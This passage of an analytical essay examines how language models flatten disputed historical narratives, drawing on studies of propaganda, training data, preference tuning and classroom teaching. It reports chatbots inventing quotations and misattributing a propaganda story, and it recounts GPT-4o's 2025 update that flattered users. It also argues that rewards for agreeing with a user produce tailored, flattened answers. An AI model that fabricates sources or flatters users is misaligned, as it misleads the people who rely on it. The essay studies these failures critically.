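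Gao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge because its marks correlated best with those of historians, at 0.77. But a version of DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested, and it came second on the first three kinds of task. It may have deserved that rank, but the result would be more credible if the judge had come from another model family.

None of this shows whether a model can read a letter or a decree as someone of the time would have. There is almost no evidence on that part of contextualisation.

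### Propaganda on the live web

Outside the laboratory, chatbots find their own documents, some of which were published to mislead them. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They gave each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about every story. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

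In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots corrected a false story about three-quarters of the time. They left the story unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, even though a search engine passed if just one relevant link on its first page avoided repeating the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

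Some of the answers traced claims to their sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not audited data. Meta AI, by contrast, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI did warn that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A year earlier, NewsGuard had noticed chatbots confusing established publications with Russian imitations, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported. Considering who made a document is of little use if the model accepts a false attribution.

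NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed. The sites may have misled it, or it may have cited them because nobody else had written about the story, which left it no other sources to check against.

NewsGuard's own audit that August found a sharper divide. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Declining fails to inform the user, but we can learn little from it about how those models weigh evidence.

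All of these stories were false and only months old, and NewsGuard had already written fact checks of them. In an old dispute, the misleading account may be in a respected book, the best evidence may be in an archive that no search engine covers, and the right answer may be that historians disagree. Success against fresh propaganda is a good sign that a model can handle questions like whether the Holocaust happened, but much weaker evidence that it can handle ones like the death toll at Nanjing.

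### A schoolgirl's diary

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, thinks chatbots are bad for primary sources in general. The main example in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) is a paragraph he uses in class from the diary of a 16-year-old he calls Setsuko S. She wrote about the battle of Saipan from the Japanese countryside in August 1944, more than a month after it had ended. She had read a Japanese newspaper's version of an American report that civilians on the island had killed themselves, and she hoped to be as strong as the women who had died.

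The diary is poor evidence of what happened on Saipan, but it is excellent evidence of what a schoolgirl in Japan read and felt obliged to write. She wrote it as homework, so a teacher would see it. Two years later she was working as a nanny for an American family, which should discourage students from taking her words as proof of a fanatical national character.

Sand asked three chatbots what a Japanese woman had written about Saipan in her diary. His translation isn't online, so the correct answer was that they didn't know. DeepSeek gave that answer. Gemini described her as a typist on the island and gave her diary an opening line that comes from a soldier's diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. Sand argues that such systems rely on the most popular sources and lose less common voices, so a Japanese woman's diary that mentions Saipan becomes another account of the battle.

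This is a weak test of how models treat primary sources, because none of the chatbots had the diary. It shows what can happen when a model answers from memory about a document it has never seen. One question to three chatbots also can't confirm Sand's suspicion that invention is "fundamental" to the design, and DeepSeek's answer counts against it.

The experiments with documents better support his broader worry. Schuster and colleagues' models followed claims that the text repeated, favoured sources with large audiences, and ranked private individuals near the bottom. Given Setsuko's paragraph and ten popular accounts of the battle, such a model might well ignore her account. But ChatGPT's answer about the Taiwanese petition shows that a chatbot can sometimes trace a claim back through the people who repeated it, which is the skill needed to weigh her diary.

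Sand could settle part of this in an afternoon by giving the chatbots the girl's paragraph and asking how she knew what had happened on Saipan. A good answer would trace the news from the island to the American press, then to a Japanese newspaper, and then to the girl, who was writing for her teacher.

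## How does training push a model towards one narrative?

ChatGPT had no copy of Setsuko's diary, so it made up quotations based on what it had learned in training. Models answer many history questions without a source document. Several stages of building a model can favour one account over another, starting with the text it learns from.

Much of the research on this measures repetition, or how often a model gives the same answer to the same question, which doesn't show whether the answer flattens a dispute. A model could tell every user that historians disagree about Stalin's intent, and explain why, and that would be a good answer despite being very repetitive. Varied answers can also flatten a dispute. If a model told four users that 300,000 people died at Nanjing and told a fifth that 40,000 died, none of the five would learn from its answer that the death toll is disputed.

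### How often the corpus contains the rarer account

*Blind Men and the Elephant* introduced a benchmark called ElephantBench in August 2026. Its 1,094 questions come from 402 disagreements between web pages. The 32 models had no documents to consult, and their instructions were to give every value they remembered if reputable sources disagreed. An LLM judge then sorted the answers into complete recall (both accounts and no error), partial recall (one account and no error) and failed recall (neither account, or an error). If C and P are the shares of complete and partial recall, then

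K = C / (C + P)

is the share of complete answers among those that got at least one account right. K therefore separates models that have forgotten a fact from models that remember only one side of it.

Kimi K3, the best model, recalled both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only one on about 45%, and neither on about 2%, so its K was 53.7%. Larger models recalled at least one account more often, but they still often recalled only one. Between the smallest and largest versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the share of questions with neither account recalled fell from 81.4% to 8.5%, while the share with only one rose from 17.0% to 59.2%.

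To see whether training text could explain this, the researchers counted the pages supporting each account in a public web corpus, leaving out the pages they had used to write the question. They estimated how recall changed when support for one account increased and support for the other stayed the same. The table shows the change in percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the page count.

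| More pages supporting | Both accounts recalled | One account recalled | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commoner account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The rarer account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Extra pages giving the more common account were mostly associated with models recalling at least one account instead of neither. Whether a model recalled both depended much more on the number of pages giving the rarer account. If the same pattern holds for Nanjing, a thousand more pages giving 300,000 deaths would not make a model any more likely to mention 200,000.

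This evidence is a correlation. Most developers don't disclose their training text, so the public corpus is only a stand-in for it. Well-covered disputes may also differ from obscure ones in ways other than coverage. For example, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and more than 100 million as estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Writers who give one of those figures may often give the other, in which case a model can learn the dispute as a single fact.

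Experiments support part of the explanation. *Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed pretraining documents about particular facts, which consistently helped or hindered models in learning them. But adding documents didn't guarantee that a model learned a fact, and removing them didn't always prevent it. The experiments also didn't test whether a model remembered two rival accounts of a fact.

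### When listing both accounts is wrong

Most of ElephantBench's questions are about small facts such as prices, vote counts and release dates, and some of the rival accounts are mistakes. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth. She was born on 26 August 1910 and baptised the next day, but one of the web pages gives 27 August as her birthday. Eighteen models gave both dates, and typically explained that the second was the day of her baptism, which she considered her true birthday. Thirteen gave only one date, and one failed.

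The explanation is the best answer. A model that replied "26 August" would also be right but would get only partial credit. A model that replied "26 or 27 August, since sources differ" would meet the condition for full credit, even though it creates a small false balance by making a known date look uncertain.

Other questions do call for both accounts. After Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister of Pakistan, was assassinated in 2007, Pakistani officials first attributed her death to a gunshot wound and then to a skull fracture. None of the 32 models recalled both. The change in the official story is an important part of that history, so leaving out either version flattens it. Kimi K3's score of 52.4% doesn't mean that it flattened nearly half of the disputes, because in some of them the second account didn't deserve a place.

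### State-controlled text

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer, and that the frequency of each answer alone can produce this result. Suppose half of the documents on a question are right and the other half contain five different errors in equal numbers. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1, making the correct answer five times as likely as any one error. If all the wrong documents made the same error, that error would also have a probability of 0.5.

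Independent mistakes tend to differ from one another, but a government can make hundreds of newspapers print the same thing. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such text from the Chinese state into models. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages from 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping.

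More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, including Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copies.

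Waight and colleagues then further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original training text, on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, or on a random sample of other Chinese documents. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

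This is good evidence that scripted text can change a model's answers, and that the effect doesn't come only from training on more Chinese text. The effect may be a different size in commercial models, which are trained on far more Chinese text and go through different training afterwards. Waight and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on those models, but they found signs that the models had learned from the same material. Given the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated media, GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

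Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Commercial models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language than in English if the country had less press freedom. This is another correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains, a developer's region affects its training text, its choice of languages and its moderation rules, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference between a Chinese model and an American one. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. The models were American, so the result is also separate from the government-mandated censorship that *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* investigates.

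All these tests were about governments and leaders, not disputed historical events. States also script accounts of the past, so the same process could easily affect those accounts, but this is an inference.

State media can make up an even larger share of the text in languages with little writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles, puts the share at up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Most Uyghur speakers live under the Chinese government, which has strong views on their region's history. Including several states' media can add rival accounts. For example, the Russian and Ukrainian articles in the dataset take opposite positions on Crimea. But a model trained only on those articles would learn the two governments' positions and might not learn any historian's.

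Censorship also removes competing accounts from a corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian web text by topic for this reason. They argue that on subjects where Russian law suppresses other views, agreement among web pages doesn't reflect a consensus in society. Pretraining treats a sentence that someone wrote under threat of prison like any other, so it doesn't apply Tucker's test of whether people were free to disagree. But a filter on the Soviet famine could remove the Kremlin's account together with the work of Russian historians such as Viktor Kondrashin, whose figures matter to the debate over genocide.

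### Choosing among probable answers

Suppose that a trained model gives one account a probability of 80% and its rival 20%. The software that runs the model still has to choose one, and a setting called temperature affects the choice. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the software raises each probability to the power of 2. Squaring 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.68, gives about 94% and 6%. With greedy choice, the software always takes the most probable option.

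| Setting | Commoner account | Rarer account |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% |

These numbers follow from the formula. The example is simpler than real use because a model chooses one token at a time, and an early word can commit it to one account before it reaches the disputed point.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1, four users in five would get the more common account and the fifth would get the rarer one, but nobody would learn that there were two. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) had five small models suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, then measured the share of people's own ideas that the models' suggestions came close to. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the average share from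 21% to 50%, compared with 89% for a second group of people. That gain was across many answers, whereas ElephantBench tests whether a single answer includes both accounts. On that benchmark, changing the temperature from 0 to 1 altered the complete recall of four models by less than half a percentage point.

A model may also prefer one answer so strongly that temperature hardly matters. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among several options, they gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases, the natural logarithms of the options' probabilities differed by over 14, making one option more than a million times as likely as another. A temperature of 2 would halve that difference but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The researchers trace this preference to training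 models to follow instructions. As the title implies, such a model may be able to describe a range of answers that it almost never gives.

### What raters prefer

Preference tuning combines the reward r with the penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual method is to maximise

average of r(y) − β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

over the model's answers y, where π_ref(y) is the original model's probability of giving the answer and π(y) is the new model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible solution, the developer can't gain by shifting a little probability from one answer to another, so the expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

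π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

Suppose the original model gives two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and β is 0.5. Suppose also that 73% of raters prefer the first answer, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 1. Training multiplies the first answer's probability by e², or about 7.39, which gives 4.43 against 0.4 for the second. After rescaling, the split is about 92:8. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 then widens the split to about 99:1, so the second answer almost disappears.

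Developers often use a smaller β, which makes the effect stronger. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. If two answers start out equally likely and 80% of raters prefer the first, the ideal solution at a β of 0.1 gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Training may stop well short of that solution, but it pushes the model towards it.

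Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority can help when raters disagree by accident. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may have been random error. But favouring the majority is a problem when the minority has a reason for its choice. If one rater in five prefers the answer that mentions Du Bois because she has read him, the formula treats her choice the same way as an accidental click.

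The same formula would make a good answer more common if raters preferred that answer. In the 60:40 example, giving the reward advantage to the second answer would raise it from 40% to 83%. If the second answer explained the dispute and the first ignored it, preference tuning would reduce flattening. It can't restore an account that the original model never gives, because zero multiplied by any reward is zero. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme result "preference collapse" and found it in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

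Raters seem to prefer familiar text, which would favour the more common account. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two pretrained models to measure how predictable the wording was in 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. The more predictable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The researchers call this typicality bias, and relate it to psychological research suggesting that people find text more truthful when it is easy to process.

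They describe the reward as the true quality of an answer plus α · ln π_ref(y), where α measures the strength of the bias. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other. Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When two answers are equally good, training favors the more familiar one. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.5, γ is 2.14 and a 60:40 split becomes 70:30. With β at 0.1, the same split becomes 94:6. These figures are illustrative, since reward scales differ between training runs.

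The link between familiarity and ratings is a correlation in existing data. Predictable wording may also be clearer, and a clear answer deserves a higher rating for helpfulness. The evidence is not specifically about history, where the bias could do more harm because raters will often know only the account they learned at school.

Direct comparisons of models before and after preference tuning show a loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and a common form of preference tuning reduced it. After tuning, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. This is not necessarily a problem, because a model should give the same answer every time to a question with one right answer.

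The earlier stage, training on examples, has less predictable effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this stage can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the chat markers separating a user's words from the model's made answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures.

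### Would a second model help?

When someone doubts one chatbot's account and asks another, agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the account is right if both models depend on the same sources.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, they had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and nearly all the metaphors compared time to either a river or a weaver. Responses from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies on different continents, were 81% similar on average and sometimes used identical phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data, text written by other models, and similar tuning as possible causes, but haven't tested which is responsible.

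Most of the requests were for creative writing or brainstorming (Allen School, University of Washington, 2026), so the results may not apply to history. AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* reports a small test that is closer to the topic. Two of ChatGPT's lists of 100 events had 18 events in common on average, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini had 14. Switching models added only slightly more variety than asking ChatGPT again. But the lists were mostly different in both cases, so the test does little to suggest that models repeat a single story.

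ElephantBench also gives some support to asking several models, since they evidently miss many of the same things but not all. Taking the best answer to each question from any of the 32 models raised complete recall from 52.4% to 81.2%. A user couldn't pick out the best answers so easily, and no model gave both accounts on the remaining 206 questions.

### Rewards for one correct answer

Developers also train models on questions whose answers software can check. A model typically gets a reward of 1 for matching the answer key and 0 for anything else. This works well for arithmetic, where a question usually has one right answer.

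Suppose a model is trained on questions like "Who invented the radio?", and a checker gives one point only for the name in the answer key. For each question, the model has a leading candidate, who matches the key 60% of the time, and a runner-up, who matches it 40% of the time. Always naming the leading candidate scores 0.6 points on average. Naming the two in proportion to their chances scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Explaining that Marconi, Popov and others each have a claim scores zero. The model therefore scores highest by naming one person without mentioning a dispute, even when it has learned about the rivals.

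*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested how this kind of reward affects a small model, Qwen3-8B. One task was to suggest diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, where several answers can be reasonable. A model trained to give one diagnosis produced an average of 0.62 correct ones in three attempts, because it often repeated itself. The same model averaged 0.67 when asked for three different diagnoses at once, and a model trained with a reward for sets of answers averaged 0.79. So the single-answer reward narrowed what the model offered but didn't erase the alternatives, since asking for them brought some back. However, the first diagnosis listed by the model rewarded for sets was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained to give one.

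History resembles diagnosis in that the evidence may support several answers. But further tests may identify a patient's illness, while we may never learn who fired first at Lexington. This difference also limits another remedy that Puri and colleagues describe, which rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. In the answer "Marconi, 60% confident", the percentage is the model's estimated chance of matching the answer key. A reader could conclude that historians are still looking for the one true inventor, when their disagreement is partly about what counts as inventing the radio.

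Developers seldom publish the questions they use, so it isn't clear how often these include history questions with a single accepted answer. Experiments support the effect of the reward, but its effect on historical narratives has only been argued for.

### When training rewards balance or agreement

A developer could respond by rewarding balance, but this risks creating false balance. Suppose a user asks whether Japanese troops massacred people at Nanjing. Before tuning, a model answers yes and gives the evidence 90% of the time, and answers that opinions differ the other 10%. If the reward model adds one point to any answer that presents two sides, and β is 0.5, tuning raises the share of answers with false balance from 10% to about 45%.

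To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on whether the evidence really is divided, so the people or models giving it would need to know which questions are open. Training a model to do well on ElephantBench would carry a similar risk, as the question about Mother Teresa shows.

This argument also rests on the formula rather than on experimental results. Ortu and colleagues found plenty of false balance in their audit but couldn't show whether training for neutrality had caused it. A model could also have learned it from newspapers.

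Training a model to please users can have a different result, because the most pleasing answer depends on who is asking. Suppose a model initially gives the Nanjing death toll as 300,000 in 60% of its answers and as 40,000 in the other 40%. If an answer earns one extra point for matching what the user already believes, and β is again 0.5, the trained model will give the higher figure 92% of the time to users who believe it, but only 17% of the time to users who believe the lower one. Both groups get a flattened account, and auditors who asked only neutral questions would miss the problem.

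In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed, but it had changed several things at once and its explanation didn't come from a controlled experiment. The case wasn't about history, but a user who asks about a massacre is even less likely than usual to spot a pleasing error, and may well give a thumbs-up to the version she learned at school.

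## What do readers take from one account or from several?

If a model gives most people the same account of an event, the damage depends on how much of that account they absorb. Researchers have tested this with AI summaries that each gave a single account. Most of the evidence on what happens when people meet rival accounts of their own past comes from classrooms in Israel and Northern Ireland, where teachers faced the question long before chatbots.

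### An accurate summary can still move opinion

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two historical events. The first was a strike in Seattle in February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The second was a series of protests that California student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front began in 1968. Those protests led many universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

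Each person read either Wikipedia's text or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they first gave it a set of survey answers, liberal for one version and conservative for the other. All the summaries were factually accurate. The opinion scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

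| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Both averages are about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", so Shu and colleagues make the effect sound larger than it is when they describe it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one.

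The result for the default summary is also weaker than it first appears, because the summary had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. The groups may have been too small to show the overall effect, although a further analysis gave moderate support to there being no effect. Another possible explanation for the overall result is that the people who read the default summary were slightly more liberal to begin with. Random assignment doesn't rule out a gap as small as 0.1.

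The deliberately liberal version gives firmer evidence because it moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative version significantly affected only conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and made the text less persuasive.

None of this shows which summary was fairest. Wikipedia was the comparison because people use it, and a text that moves readers away from its emphasis could give them a better or worse view.

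The experiment covered only two events and one model from 2024. GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, but the researchers didn't test those on readers. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell expected no effect for famous events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, because many people already have strong views about them. If so, a model's account of the Nanjing massacre would influence an American who had never heard of it more than a Chinese student who learned about it at school.

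Summaries of present-day controversies seem to have a similar effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) reports that summaries on mock search pages moved 2,004 participants towards whatever stance the summary took, and that the effect varied with people's familiarity with the issue. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell called the effects of the historical summaries modest but thought they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment on historical summaries can't confirm that, since it measured opinions only once, straight after reading.

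### What a quiz can't detect

People also remember more from AI summaries. In the first of two experiments in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a blog post by experts. The ChatGPT readers did better on a quiz (*d* = 0.48), but the researchers had given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to include that information.

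The second experiment, which compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, was fairer, and its questions covered facts that appeared in every version. The effect was again 0.48, so a random reader of the AI summary would outscore a random reader of Wikipedia about 63% of the time. Telling people that a machine had written the text made no significant difference, and neither slant prevented the gain. Karell and colleagues note that the AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard measures of readability, but they didn't test whether this explained the gain.

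This second experiment used the same events, four versions and number of participants as the one by Shu and colleagues, so the two papers apparently describe the same group of readers. Under the historian's rule about independent witnesses, they count as one source. Together they suggest that a text can teach people more facts while also shifting their opinions, so learning the facts correctly doesn't protect readers from a slant.

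The quiz could not have detected flattening, because every question had to be answerable from every version. That ruled out questions about anything one version mentioned and another omitted, including a rival account. The quiz also tested recall immediately after reading, not whether people understood why anyone might disagree.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested a text with several perspectives, although the topic was data privacy rather than history. AI models passed the balanced text along a chain, and people read either the original or the final version. Readers of the final version agreed less that the text presented multiple perspectives fairly (4.85, compared with 5.90 for the original) and felt they understood the issue less well (3.39, compared with 4.71). They were no more likely to think that the issue had one correct answer. A balanced answer can therefore lose much of its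 value when another model summarises it, even if the reader still sees that people disagree.

### A textbook with two narratives

Readers accept accounts of a distant strike more easily than an account that blames their own people. In 2002 the Palestinian education professor Sami Adwan and the Israeli psychologist Dan Bar-On brought together six Palestinian and six Jewish Israeli teachers to write a history textbook for both school systems. *Learning Each Other's Historical Narrative in Israeli and Palestinian Schools* explains that the two sides didn't have enough common ground for a single narrative. Each group therefore wrote its own, and the book prints the two side by side in the pupils' own language.

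The teachers' first three subjects, according to Adwan and Bar-On's *Shared history project*, were the Balfour Declaration of 1917, in which Britain supported a Jewish national home in Palestine; the war of 1948; and the Palestinian uprising of 1987. The teachers kept meeting during severe violence. Education ministries on both sides later banned the book, The Forward reported in *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics*.

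Adwan and Bar-On planned an evaluation for 2007 in which sixteen teachers would each teach one class with the new book and one with the usual text. Observers would compare what the pupils learned and how their attitudes changed. The project listed more open and tolerant attitudes among its signs of success, but as an aim rather than a finding. The finished book shows that people in conflict can agree on how to set out their disagreement, but it is little evidence of what a fifteen-year-old takes from reading it.

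The book's two-column design also suggests that all Israelis have one view and all Palestinians another. Adwan and Bar-On recognised this weakness and considered adding a second narrative from each side. Even four columns wouldn't show a pupil which claims had good evidence.

### Three lessons about 1948

In *Increasing Understanding or Undermining National Heritage*, Goldberg compared this kind of teaching with two alternatives. In Israel, 100 Jewish and 78 Arab high school students studied the war of 1948 and the flight and expulsion of the Palestinians who became refugees. Israelis commemorate the war as their War of Independence, while Palestinians call it the Nakba, or catastrophe.

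Goldberg assigned the pupils at random to one of three lessons. One presented the official account from an authorised textbook. In another, pupils practised reading without judging and then read excerpts from a dual-narrative textbook. In the third, they learned to evaluate conflicting Jewish and Palestinian sources. The texts were equally long and contained essentially the same basic facts. Each lesson lasted about 45 minutes.

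About two weeks later, 120 of the pupils met in small Jewish-Arab groups, along with others who had not taken any of the lessons. Each group tried to agree on who was responsible for the refugee problem.

| Lesson | Jewish pupils' interest in the other side's view, before and after | Arab pupils' interest, before and after | Discussions that reached agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official account | 3.18, 3.15 | 3.87, 3.36 | 5 of 13 |
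| Two narratives | 3.42, 3.45 | 3.77, 4.21 | 8 of 15 |
| Comparing sources | 3.53, 3.58 | 4.00, 4.05 | 12 of 16 |
| None | | | 4 of 17 |

The official account reduced Arab pupils' interest in the Jewish perspective, while the two narratives increased it. These were the only significant changes in interest. Jewish pupils' interest barely changed, perhaps because the official account was already their own. None of the lessons weakened pupils' identification with their nation, the effect that critics of such teaching fear. The drop among Arab pupils suggests that a language model's flattened answer may put off the people whose account it omits.

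Comparing sources produced the most agreement, but only its difference from no lesson was statistically significant. It differed from reading two narratives by three or four discussions, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger when the two lessons are considered together. In those groups, about 30% of each pupil's remarks expressed agreement, compared with 21% in the others.

*'Look, Each Side Says Something Different'* (Goldberg and Ron, 2014) seems to describe the same discussions. It reports that Jewish pupils dominated them less after either of these two lessons, and that groups agreed less often on how to solve the refugee problem after the official account than after no lesson.

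### How the pupils reached agreement

Goldberg's transcripts show why agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Nira, who was Jewish, and Amani, who was Arab, had compared sources. Amani said that soldiers had told her grandparents to leave their village for two weeks, and that they could never return. Nira had read that Arab states persuaded Palestinians to leave, but added "don't know how true it is", and placed most of the responsibility on the Israeli army.

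That is good sourcing, but when the two girls listed the causes they agreed on, they included the Arab states anyway. Historians have found no general order from Arab governments to leave, though some local commanders evacuated villages. Nira and Amani seem to have kept a doubtful claim because it helped them compromise, and neither questioned the family story the way Nira had questioned the text.

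Yakov and Miyada, who had read the two narratives, also agreed. They asked each other how a Jewish leader might have decided or how a refugee might have felt, but paid little attention to evidence. Yakov thought that the more opinions he heard, the closer he would get to what really happened. False balance rests on the same reasoning, but ten poorly supported opinions can leave a listener further from the truth than one good document. Miyada valued the Israeli account partly because it revealed the other side's strengths and weaknesses. Goldberg (2017), in *The useful past in negotiation*, likewise found that adolescents used the other side's narrative strategically, so people can know an account without sympathizing with it.

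The kind of lesson even affected whom pupils blamed. *Looking at their side of the conflict* (2014), which appears to draw on the same lessons, reports that Jewish pupils accepted more responsibility for their own side after comparing sources and less after reading two narratives. Arab pupils did the opposite. Both groups therefore blamed the Israeli side more after comparing sources and less after reading two narratives. Developers can't assume that an answer's layout is neutral just because its facts stay the same.

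### Keeping the parts that fit

A single lesson can't show what happens to pupils who study both sides for years. In Northern Ireland, unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. The school curriculum gave both communities equal attention, and pupils usually worked from written accounts and other evidence left by participants.

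*Trying to "See Things Differently"* (Barton and McCully, 2012) draws on interviews with 253 pupils from 11 schools, aged about 12 to 14. The pupils sorted 28 historical pictures into groups and chose the ones they identified with. They valued the balance of their lessons and criticised the one-sided history they heard outside school. But pupils who had finished the third year of history were more likely to identify with one community's past than those who had finished the first. They also had more historical knowledge to support that identification. A first-year pupil might point to a British flag in a photograph, while a third-year pupil could name the unionist leader Edward Carson and the militia he founded.

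Barton and McCully interviewed different pupils at each age and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the lessons strengthened these loyalties or whether teenagers become more political whatever they study. But three years of carefully balanced lessons evidently didn't prevent the loyalties from growing stronger.

Rory and Dermot, two Catholic boys from Belfast, praised school history for looking at both sides. They had studied Carson that year but at first failed to recognise him. Rory said that Protestants had shut Catholics inside the city in the siege of Derry, but the Protestants were the ones inside. Dermot found the First World War useful mainly for explaining the Irish rising of 1916. Other pupils did better. Dale and Stan, both Protestants, remained unionists but could explain why the rebels of 1916 wanted independence, and John and Ted largely rejected their community's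 version. Barton and McCully chose these pairs because they were articulate, so the pairs don't show how common each response was.

The pupils knew little about the other community and weren't very curious about it, but they almost never disparaged it, so hostility doesn't explain the selection well. In an earlier article on the same interviews, *You can form your own point of view*, McCully and Barton reported that pupils wanted history lessons to be more relevant to the present. In their 2012 article, they recommend teaching that engages pupils' emotions, examines how people use the past today, and shows the disagreements within each community. One girl thought murals of the Irish famine showed how Protestants had made Catholics suffer. An account with more than two sides would have included absentee landlords and the British government's inaction.

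### Side by side, or compared?

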